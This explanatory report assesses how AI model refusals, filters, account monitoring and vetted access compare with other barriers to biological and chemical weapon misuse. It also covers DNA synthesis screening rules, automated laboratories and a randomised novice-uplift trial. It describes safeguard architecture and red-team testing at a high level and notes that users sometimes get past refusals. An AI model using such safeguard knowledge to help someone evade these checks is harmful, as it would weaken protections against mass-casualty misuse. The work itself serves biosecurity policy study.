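# AI Refusals as One Barrier Among Several to Catastrophic Misuse

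## The barriers to catastrophic misuse and where AI refusals stand among them

An AI refusal occurs when a model declines to do what a user asks. Companies that develop large language models train them to refuse requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and back the training with filters and monitoring. These recent safeguards add to much older obstacles to causing mass harm with such weapons, including the need to acquire scientific knowledge, laboratory skill and materials, and to avoid police attention. Some of the older obstacles are weakening, which raises the question of whether AI refusals will matter more or less if this continues.

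AI refusals could matter either more or less when few other barriers remain. They could matter more because a refusal may be the last barrier between an ill-intentioned user and a weapon. They could matter less because a person who faces few other obstacles may have little need of an AI model, and because a safeguard that was adequate alongside six others may be quite inadequate with only one other.

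The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic turned on stricter weapons-related protections with Claude Opus 4 and called the step precautionary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) likewise says that the company activated its safeguards without definitive evidence that they were needed. Both companies acted because they could not rule out a danger, which is a weaker basis than a demonstrated danger and a reason for caution about any confident figure for what refusals prevent.

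### Barriers, chokepoints and erosion

Catastrophic misuse here means deliberately using an AI model to try to cause mass harm with a biological or chemical weapon. A barrier is anything that makes an attempt at mass harm less likely to succeed, whether or not anyone designed it to. Export licences are barriers, and so is the difficulty of laboratory work, which nobody designed as a barrier and no agency maintains.

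Every barrier has a pass probability, the chance that a given actor gets past it. A barrier erodes when that probability rises over time because technology gets cheaper, skills spread or rules lapse. The same barrier can erode for one actor but not another. For example, a drop in a machine's price changes little for a government that already owns several.

A chokepoint is a barrier at a step that most attempts must pass through and that few suppliers control. Commercial DNA synthesis is the usual example. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls it a critical control point because it turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule, and the manufacturer can check the order and the customer before shipping. A chokepoint can weaken as the number of suppliers grows, even if nobody breaks a rule.

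Barriers to biological and chemical attack fall into seven general kinds. The first is intent, since most people who could do great harm do not want to. This barrier is far from complete, however. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the US intelligence community judged in 2026 that several states probably maintain offensive programmes. The second barrier is knowledge, which includes the ability to tell a sound source from a wrong one. The third is practical skill, much of which is tacit knowledge that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Chan and colleagues find in the controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial obstacles even for people with AI help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rests on the similar hypothesis that laboratory skill and troubleshooting are among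 the main bottlenecks for a novice.

Access to materials and equipment is the barrier that governments and companies can most easily influence, through licences, customer checks and suppliers' judgement. In 2026, some of these controls are lapsing while governments rebuild others. Police and intelligence agencies can detect an attempt, as can a colleague or vendor who notices something odd. Detection can interrupt an attempt at any stage, and the risk of being caught deters people from trying. Public health response is the last barrier. Surveillance, treatment and vaccines cannot prevent a release, but they can keep it from causing mass harm.

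AI refusals can make it harder to acquire dangerous knowledge and, to the extent that a model can coach someone through failed work, practical skill. Monitoring accounts helps a little with detection. Refusals do not affect the supply of materials or the capacity of hospitals. They resemble a chokepoint in that few companies sell access to the strongest models, but an attempt need not involve an AI model, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, are a possible substitute.

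### The refusal layer, part by part

The refusal layer consists of a hosted AI model's safeguards: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring backed by action against accounts. Two other measures are closely related: vetted access, which determines who is exempt from the safeguards, and the removal of hazardous training data, which changes what the model learns in training.

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it hazardous requests and rewarding it for declining or for leaving the hazardous part out of its answer. The resulting behaviour operates in every conversation and needs no second system to enforce it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responded safely to 99.8% of the severe biology requests in the company's own test set, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use requests,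 which have both beneficial and harmful applications. The trade-off was that Astra avoided needless refusals on benign questions slightly less often than Sol, at 97.8%.

These numbers depend heavily on who writes the test. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested Astra's safeguarded configuration on its own set of requests. OpenAI reports in the same card that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Part of the gap probably reflects disagreement over what the model should refuse. Refusals are also limited because no amount of training lets the model check who is typing. It has only the text of the conversation, and a vaccine researcher and an impostor can ask the same question in the same words. Users do sometimes get past refusals, so developers do not rely on them alone.

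**Filters on inputs and outputs.** Filters are separate systems that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained on written rules about what to allow. When a classifier flagged a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model in August 2026, the system passed the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. At OpenAI, a fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model then compares the response with a taxonomy of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk part. For higher-risk uses, a further classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second check runs.

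A filter can catch requests that a trained refusal misses, as long as the two do not fail on the same ones. OpenAI trains them separately for this reason. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with its filters switched off rarely refused the requests in one biology benchmark. Every version with full production safeguards refused them throughout, and OpenAI corrected the model's weak refusals after SecureBio reported them. This is the result that layered safeguards should produce, although one benchmark is limited evidence.

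It is hard to decide how much a filter should block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, and in its own testing biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. After the change, most health and classroom questions got through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not, even from people who work in those fields. A filter also protects only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse, disclosed by Anthropic in a risk report that same August, that was unrelated to how well the filters worked when they were on.

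**Monitoring and account action.** Monitoring can follow an account over weeks, whereas refusals and filters mostly assess each request as it arrives. OpenAI escalates accounts that pass a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. It may then watch the account more closely, move it to a stricter configuration, cut off its access to advanced biology or ban it. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer slipping through because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps, giving the company more chances to detect them. If one or two good answers are enough, monitoring is much less valuable.

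There is some evidence that monitoring finds real cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 across seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. The obvious weakness is timing, since review often comes after the user has already received some help. Banning an account also doesn't change the user's intentions. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool in a field where so much legitimate work looks suspicious.

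**Vetted access for professionals.** A strict filter is tolerable only if the people it wrongly blocks can get access another way, so developers have set up separate access for them. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their intended uses before they receive more permissive treatment. Even then, OpenAI keeps monitoring in place and blocks the highest-risk categories. It also restricts access to its specialised biology models. At a launch in April 2026, it admitted only selected enterprise customers with legitimate research and strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable with strict biology safeguards for everyone and Mythos with looser ones for verified users. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*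 describes work with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models.

Vetting provides information about who is asking, which the other safeguards lack. It can do little to stop someone in good standing who decides to cause harm.

**Removal of hazardous training data.** Before training a model, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the data, so that the model has less to reveal however the conversation goes. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability through further training, and conclude that filtering data is not enough by itself. Filtering is also harder for a general-purpose model, because hazardous and ordinary biology overlap. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists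 have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data. But the descriptions of training data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 mention only general cleaning and filtering, not the removal of weapons-related biology.

The two companies' newest models keep the same basic arrangement. Anthropic still offers a guarded model to all users and a looser one to approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month and rates it High for biological and chemical capability, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. The same rating triggered the safeguards on its predecessor. Practice varies more across the industry. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such commitments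 remained voluntary.

### Who has to get past the barriers

The probability of passing a barrier depends as much on the actor as on the barrier. Most actors discussed in the literature fall into five types.

A novice has no relevant scientific training and faces nearly every barrier in full. A trained individual also works alone but has studied or practised a relevant science. Chan and colleagues suggest that such people may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. An organised group pools skills, money and premises, and can put information to practical use in ways that a lone actor could not. An insider already has legitimate access to a laboratory, to materials or to a vetted account, and so has already passed several barriers. A state has its own specialists and infrastructure. AI may add proportionally little to its capabilities,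 though Chan and colleagues caution that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for a state.

Developers' thresholds match these types only loosely. OpenAI's High level covers help to novices with known threats, and its Critical level help to experts with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets its lower threshold at significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, which overlaps both the novice and the trained individual. The upper threshold is a model that could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists on a well-resourced team. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold and judges that it falls short of the upper one. The safeguards on general-access products are therefore aimed mainly at the less skilled end of the range, and their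 record there is little evidence of how well they would work against states.

### Three measures of value

Whether refusals matter depends on what one measures. If *R* is the chance of a successful attack without refusals and *r* is the chance with them, one can measure the share of risk that refusals remove, (*R* − *r*)/*R*, or the amount they remove, *R* − *r*, or ask whether the remaining risk, *r*, is acceptable.

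Some invented figures show how the measures can diverge. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack is 2 in 10,000 without refusals and 1 in 10,000 with them, so that refusals remove half the risk. If the other barriers erode until both chances are ten times higher, refusals still remove half the risk, but that half has grown from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. Abandoning refusals would then be a much worse mistake than before. The risk that remains with refusals in place has also grown tenfold, and a society that could tolerate the old level may be unable to tolerate the new one. Refusals can therefore become more important even as they stop being sufficient.

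In the example, the share stays at one half while everything else changes, but it might not. If the erosion makes the help that a refusal withholds easier to get elsewhere, the share falls too.

Acceptability differs from the other two because it requires a standard as well as an estimate. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk that remains in this category with its safeguards in place as "low, but still not negligible", a qualitative judgement that another reader of the same evidence could dispute. Published refusal rates do not settle any of the three. A model that responds safely to 99.8% of severe test requests has not removed 99.8% of the risk, because a person it refuses may try again, may find help elsewhere, or might have failed in the laboratory even with help.

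## Which barriers are weakening and which are being rebuilt

The other barriers to catastrophic misuse have moved in different directions, so AI refusals do not necessarily become more important each year. Since 2023 the United States has let a programme for securing dangerous chemicals expire. It also left its rules on synthetic DNA unsettled for eighteen months, then replaced them with stricter ones. Meanwhile, laboratory machines have taken over more of the work that once required trained people.

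How easily a weakened barrier can be restored depends on why it weakened. Governments can do little about falling prices, but they can do more about a machine that supplies the skill its user lacks, because whoever makes or runs it can attach conditions to its use. A lapsed rule should be the easiest to restore, although the American record suggests that even this can take years.

### Cheaper DNA and the machines that make it

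*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes how, over two decades, DNA synthesis became cheaper and more accessible and moved from specialised institutions to a global network of suppliers. Customers now include community laboratories as well as universities and drug companies.

The long fall in DNA synthesis prices is well established, but it is harder to tell whether prices are still falling. Zakaria and colleagues give a forecast that the DNA synthesis market will grow from $5.95 billion in 2026 to $24.06 billion in 2034, but this is a forecast of revenue, which can quadruple whether prices fall, stay flat or rise. Further price cuts would probably matter less than past ones, because once a small laboratory can afford an order, halving the price again doesn't reduce the skill the work requires or weaken the supplier's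 checks.

The number of suppliers may matter more than the price, because a barrier that depends on hundreds of separate companies is harder to maintain than one that depends on five. Zakaria and colleagues put the number of known suppliers worldwide at more than 700. Only 69 of them can be identified from public information as screening their orders. The true number is probably higher, since a company may screen without saying so publicly. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, even count some public uncertainty about who screens as a goal.

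Benchtop synthesizers also weaken the chokepoint, because they make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. This puts production beyond the reach of controls on commercial suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. It is unclear how many laboratories own one. The best public evidence of their spread is indirect: the newest screening rules and proposals in the United States, Britain, the European Union and New Zealand all cover them. Regulators can still require a check before a machine prints anything, because each machine has a manufacturer and runs on software.

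### Skill built into machines

Laboratory trials with novices test whether AI advice can make up for a lack of tacit knowledge, but an automated laboratory could make the user's skill unnecessary.

A striking recent example is AutoDNA, which scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user asks in ordinary language for an experiment, and AI agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write the code that drives the instruments, analyse the results and revise the plan. In most earlier automated laboratories, experts configured the instruments and fixed the workflow in advance, and AI helped only at certain stages (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). AutoDNA's designers instead gave the model a plain-language description of what each instrument does and how to operate it through code. Separate software checks the programs, tracks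 the state of each instrument and schedules the work.

AutoDNA coordinated more than 20 types of instrument and reached DNA synthesis yields comparable to those that experts had optimised, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026). It also ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster. 江 reports that in one demonstration it wrote digital data into DNA and recovered the data exactly, which took 11,382 hardware operations. Such a long run is a good test because small errors in biological work tend to accumulate.

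*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, a preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists serving non-specialists among the aims of autonomous research. If engineers fully achieved that aim, a lack of tacit knowledge would no longer be a barrier for anyone who could use such a laboratory.

AutoDNA is still some way from that point. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, replenished supplies, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. Turner concludes that the *Nature* paper neither shows that novices could do dangerous biological work nor measures how much help they would get.

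With AutoDNA, the person who requests an experiment needs less skill, but only because other people have already built their own skill into the laboratory. Those people are also well placed to check what the laboratory does. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, told *Nature* that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause an experiment in progress. AutoDNA currently simulates its instrument code before running it, which can catch a mistake such as measuring a sample that is not yet in the instrument. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou argued that this check provides operational safety but not biosecurity, which would require someone to screen the proposed experiment itself. An automated laboratory that served outside customers could therefore weaken the skill barrier but also create a new point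 at which dangerous requests could be stopped. Which effect was larger would depend on whether its operators checked requests.

Other projects show the same trend. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a collaboration between OpenAI and a biotechnology company in which an AI-driven system ran more than 36,000 tests over two months and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with a published benchmark. One of the scientists involved did not know at the start whether the system could design a single experiment.

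Progress in laboratory automation may also not be smooth. In 2023, researchers at a robotic materials laboratory in California reported making dozens of new materials in days, but later had to correct the paper after outside researchers questioned the results. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* uses the case to distinguish speed from reliability. Biology may be even harder to automate. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous instructions among the problems automated experiments still face. Experienced scientists often notice such problems without being able to explain how.

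Forecasts go further than the results so far. In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, a survey of coming developments for NTI, Teran writes that cloud laboratories and automated platforms are removing the need for years of hands-on training and may allow fully automated research within a decade. Teran also expects facilities with minimal human involvement to multiply within 6 to 18 months. AutoDNA makes the general direction credible, but it is weaker evidence that the need for training has already gone, because it relied on many trained people. Access is also a barrier, since a well-equipped automated laboratory is expensive and has staff and records, and a lone novice cannot simply walk in and use one.

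### The lapse of chemical security rules

Regulation has weakened more abruptly. From 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required high-risk sites to meet 18 security standards on matters such as perimeters and access. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 American facilities that produced, used or stored hazardous chemicals. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections. The programme ended in July 2023, when its legal authority expired.

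The fullest public account of the aftermath is *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Owners of high-risk sites now decide for themselves how much security they need. They can no longer have staff and visitors vetted against the federal terrorist watchlist, which private companies cannot access. Government officials and the industry representatives GAO interviewed agreed that the end of this vetting was the most serious loss.

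The vetting scheme covered about 500,000 people and cost the government around $500,000 a year. According to DHS, it identified 13 people who were on the watchlist. Being on a watchlist does not prove that someone planned an attack, and the count leaves out anyone who stayed away because they expected a check. Almost any barrier, including AI refusals, is similarly hard to judge because nobody can count the attempts it deterred.

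The voluntary help that was supposed to fill the gap has also shrunk. GAO found that the federal staff working on chemical security fell from 214 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. The agency responsible cut most on-site assessments but still offers training and guidance. Company representatives said they had lost long-standing contacts who knew their sites, and no longer knew whom to call with a security question.

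GAO recommended that the government create a voluntary way to vet staff. DHS disagreed, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and argued that it already gave companies enough help. The recommendation remains open.

None of this shows how much more likely a chemical attack has become. Officials told GAO that they had not assessed the effects of ending the programme, and GAO judged the old inspection data too unreliable to analyse. Some sites have presumably kept the fences and access controls they installed when the rules were in force. The lapse certainly removed a set of protections and so weakened this barrier, but nobody can responsibly put a number on how much it raised the probability that an attacker gets past it.

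### The new US policy on synthetic DNA

For a while, American rules on DNA synthesis seemed to be heading the same way. Companies began developing screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government first issued guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In April 2024 the Biden administration went further with a rule that would require buyers with federal research funding to use suppliers that screened their orders. The requirement was to begin in April 2025 with sequences of 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) or longer, and the threshold was to drop to 50 in October 2026.

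In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. For more than a year, the government's page on the rules, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that a new version was on the way. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

The new policy, known as NSTM-6, is considerably stricter. It works in four steps:

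1. An organisation that receives federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified companies, which the policy calls Adherent Suppliers.
2. The supplier verifies who the customer is and passes every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service.
3. The screening service checks the order for sequences of concern, meaning stretches of genetic material with links to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
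4. The supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve and keeps its records for at least eight years.

The biggest change is in who checks suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards for screening services and verify that each service meets them, while the health department maintains a public list of approved suppliers. NIST will also run adversarial tests to find weaknesses before others do. Companies that vouch for themselves have little reason to look hard for their own failures, so independent testing could matter more than the lower length threshold.

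The rules for benchtop machines are also new. The 2024 framework covered their sale, and NSTM-6 also governs their use. The machine itself must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. This hardware refusal has an advantage over the refusals AI companies train into their models, because it applies when information becomes a physical object.

A violation can immediately end an institution's funding and make it ineligible for federal money for up to five years, according to NTI, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also pursue false statements about compliance under its anti-fraud law. Universities are likely to take these penalties seriously because few could absorb the loss of federal funding.

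The policy binds only people and organisations that take federal research money, which is a large limitation. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States takes place without such funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may well choose to screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward, but nothing obliges them to. How much NSTM-6 protects against people outside the grant system therefore depends on suppliers' business decisions.

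Another weakness is that the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, about a year after the old framework was due to reach the same 50-nucleotide threshold. NIST's work depends on available funding, and a future administration can rewrite the policy without asking Congress, as happened with the 2024 framework. Monrad and colleagues consider the policy a major step but acknowledge that technical change could one day make screening less robust than they had hoped.

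The administration has tightened oversight of dangerous research too. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy that treats some categories of research as too risky to pursue. The policy makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work. Such rules are aimed at legitimate laboratories, so they affect insiders more than novices.

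### Pressure for a law

Only legislation can extend screening to every buyer in the United States, and two bills would do so. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one of them, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment to people in the United States, whoever pays for it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules for screening orders and customers, enforced through audits and surprise tests. Courts could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company. The department would have to review its rules at least every two years, which would help them keep pace with the technology.

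The House counterpart to S. 3741, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026. S. 3741 went to Senate Commerce and H.R. 10197 to House Energy and Commerce, where PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), still lists it. Both bills will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. NTI's analysts urge sponsors to merge the two into a single bill for the next Congress.

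Support for a screening law is unusually broad. On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter (reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026) asking legislators to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and of the equipment that makes them. FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, as well as Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that manufacture synthetic DNA (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

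The AI executives who signed run companies with their own refusal layers, and they have asked the government to strengthen a barrier that does not depend on AI models. One plausible reading is that they do not want refusals to be the only barrier. A less generous reading is that they support screening because someone else would pay for it. But the DNA manufacturers, who would pay for it, signed too. They have a commercial reason to want a law, since companies that screen have to compete with companies that skip the expense, and a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage.

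Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, favour a screening mandate but warn that it might protect large companies from competition, because they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. They also point out that rules tied to fixed lists can go out of date. S. 3741 addresses some of these concerns with quicker review for established institutions and exemptions for plainly harmless products. The more serious obstacle is that Congress, according to Mehta and Hopkins, is enacting fewer bills than ever before.

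### Screening rules outside the United States

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 that covers customers, sequences and benchtop equipment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would require all companies selling or manufacturing synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027. They also report that New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill, which would make screening compulsory, has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

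The only one of these measures already in force outside the United States is voluntary. How much that matters depends on how far American and European rules reach. Mehta and Hopkins are optimistic because American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a US rule covering the whole market could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders.

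Zakaria and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that the remaining risk depends on the least strict suppliers, who can offer lower prices and faster delivery because they do not screen orders. They also expect the gap between countries to widen, as those that screen build up expertise and the others fall further behind. Both arguments can be right. The share of global orders a rule covers shows how much ordinary trade it reaches, but it is a poor measure of protection against a determined person, who does not choose a supplier the way an average customer does. The new rules probably hinder people who lack the knowledge or patience to look for another supplier more than they hinder capable groups.

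### The direction of each barrier

Public evidence is much thinner for the barriers that do not depend on goods or machines, though knowledge is a partial exception. Teran reports that language models now outperform human virologists on expert-level questions, so the knowledge barrier has weakened wherever safeguards do not block the answers. There is no good evidence of a trend in intent. American intelligence agencies have become more willing to say publicly that some states run offensive programmes, but that could reflect a change in what they disclose. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets have stalled biosecurity policy work at the US health department, though this is only indirect evidence about how well hospitals and disease surveillance would cope with an attack.

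The table separates some barriers into parts, because the parts are moving in different directions.

| Barrier | Direction | Main cause | How sure the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Unknown | None established | Very weak |
| Knowledge | Weakening | More capable AI models | Strong on what models can answer, weaker on what people do with the answers |
| Practical skill | Weakening slowly | Skill built into automated laboratories | Moderate: AutoDNA worked, but on a narrow range of experiments and with trained people behind it |
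| Cost of synthetic DNA | Weakened over two decades; recent direction unclear | Cheaper technology | Strong on the long fall, weak on the present |
| Checks on DNA orders | Strengthening | NSTM-6, with laws pending in the US, EU and New Zealand | Strong on the rules, but their effect is untested |
| Access to synthesis equipment | Weakening now; US checks due by October 2027 | Spread of benchtop machines | Weak on numbers, strong on the planned rules |
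| Security of chemical facilities | Weakened since 2023 | Expired US programme and staff cuts | Certain on the lapse, unknown on its effect |
| Detection | Mixed | More reporting of suspicious DNA orders, less federal contact with chemical sites | Weak |
| Public health response | Unclear | Staff and budget cuts in the US health department | Weak and indirect |

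## Uplift: what a refusal withholds

A refusal can lower the risk of misuse by no more than the withheld help would have raised it. It changes nothing for a person who would have learned the same things from a textbook, or who would have failed in the laboratory even with the help.

### Help compared with what

Uplift is how much better a person performs with AI help than with only other resources, such as the internet, textbooks or colleagues (the counterfactual). If *p*₀ is the chance of completing a task with the other resources alone and *p*₁ is the chance with AI added, the absolute uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀ and the relative uplift is *p*₁/*p*₀. If nobody could get around a refusal or replace the help it withholds, it would lower the chance from *p*₁ to *p*₀. The absolute uplift is therefore the most a refusal can lower the chance, and real refusals lower it by less.

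Chan and colleagues use "uplift" differently, defining capability uplift as an AI system's ability to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. This definition leaves out what the user could have done without the system. The definition that matters for refusals comes from a RAND-led study, quoted by Signature Science (2026), which defines human uplift studies as measuring AI's effects on human performance "relative to a status quo".

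A model's uplift can depend on what is taken as the status quo. The AI developer Reflection tested whether its model Beam helped novices with a biological planning exercise more than Kimi K3, another company's model, did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents this comparison as evidence on the marginal risk of releasing Beam. A new model could add nothing compared with an existing model and still add a good deal compared with a search engine.

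Benchmarks score a model's answers without having anyone use them, so they don't measure how much the model helps a person. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio excluded refused answers from the score, so it reflects what the model knows, not what an ordinary user can get through its safeguards. On most of the multiple-choice biology benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, models were mostly below the experts in early 2023 but soon approached perfect scores. When every new model gets a nearly perfect score, a benchmark can no longer show how much one model improves on another.

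### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that Active Site ran it because OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties earlier that year, and nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

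*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial is unusually relevant to refusals because the developers' safety classifiers were off, so it comes closer than most to measuring the help that those classifiers would withhold.

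Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled viral reverse genetics, the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Before seeing any results, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was completion of a core workflow made up of three of the five tasks.

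| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | *P* = 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | *P* = 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | *P* = 0.025 |
| Estimated success on a typical task, all tasks pooled | – | – | 1.42 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

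AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but the results on partial progress were slightly more favourable to it. People who had AI completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. These step results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people who pass one step go on to the next, so the 22 comparisons are far from independent. Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the evidence from all the steps into a probability that AI helped. That probability was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

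The pooled estimate in the last row comes from a similar model. Its central value suggests that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is only suggestive. The significant result for cell culture among regular attenders deserves similar caution, because it is one of many comparisons and leaves out everyone who gave up.

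### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people finished the core workflow, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that AI made novices worse. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting novices' chances of success by three quarters or more than doubling them.

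Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did. At the observed rates, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is more informative about large effects. If 40% of the AI group had been able to finish, about 31 people would have done so, but only four did. A standard calculation from the counts puts the effect of AI between about ten percentage points worse and seven points better, which excludes the increase of more than twenty points that the researchers had planned for. The trial is therefore strong evidence that, in the summer of 2025, AI could not turn the average beginner into a competent virologist in two months. It is only weak evidence against a modest gain, which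 could still matter if many people made the attempt.

The setting also differed from real life. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which made the work easier. Participants could not ask another person for help, study at home or continue past eight weeks, which made it harder. They also completed separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in real life.

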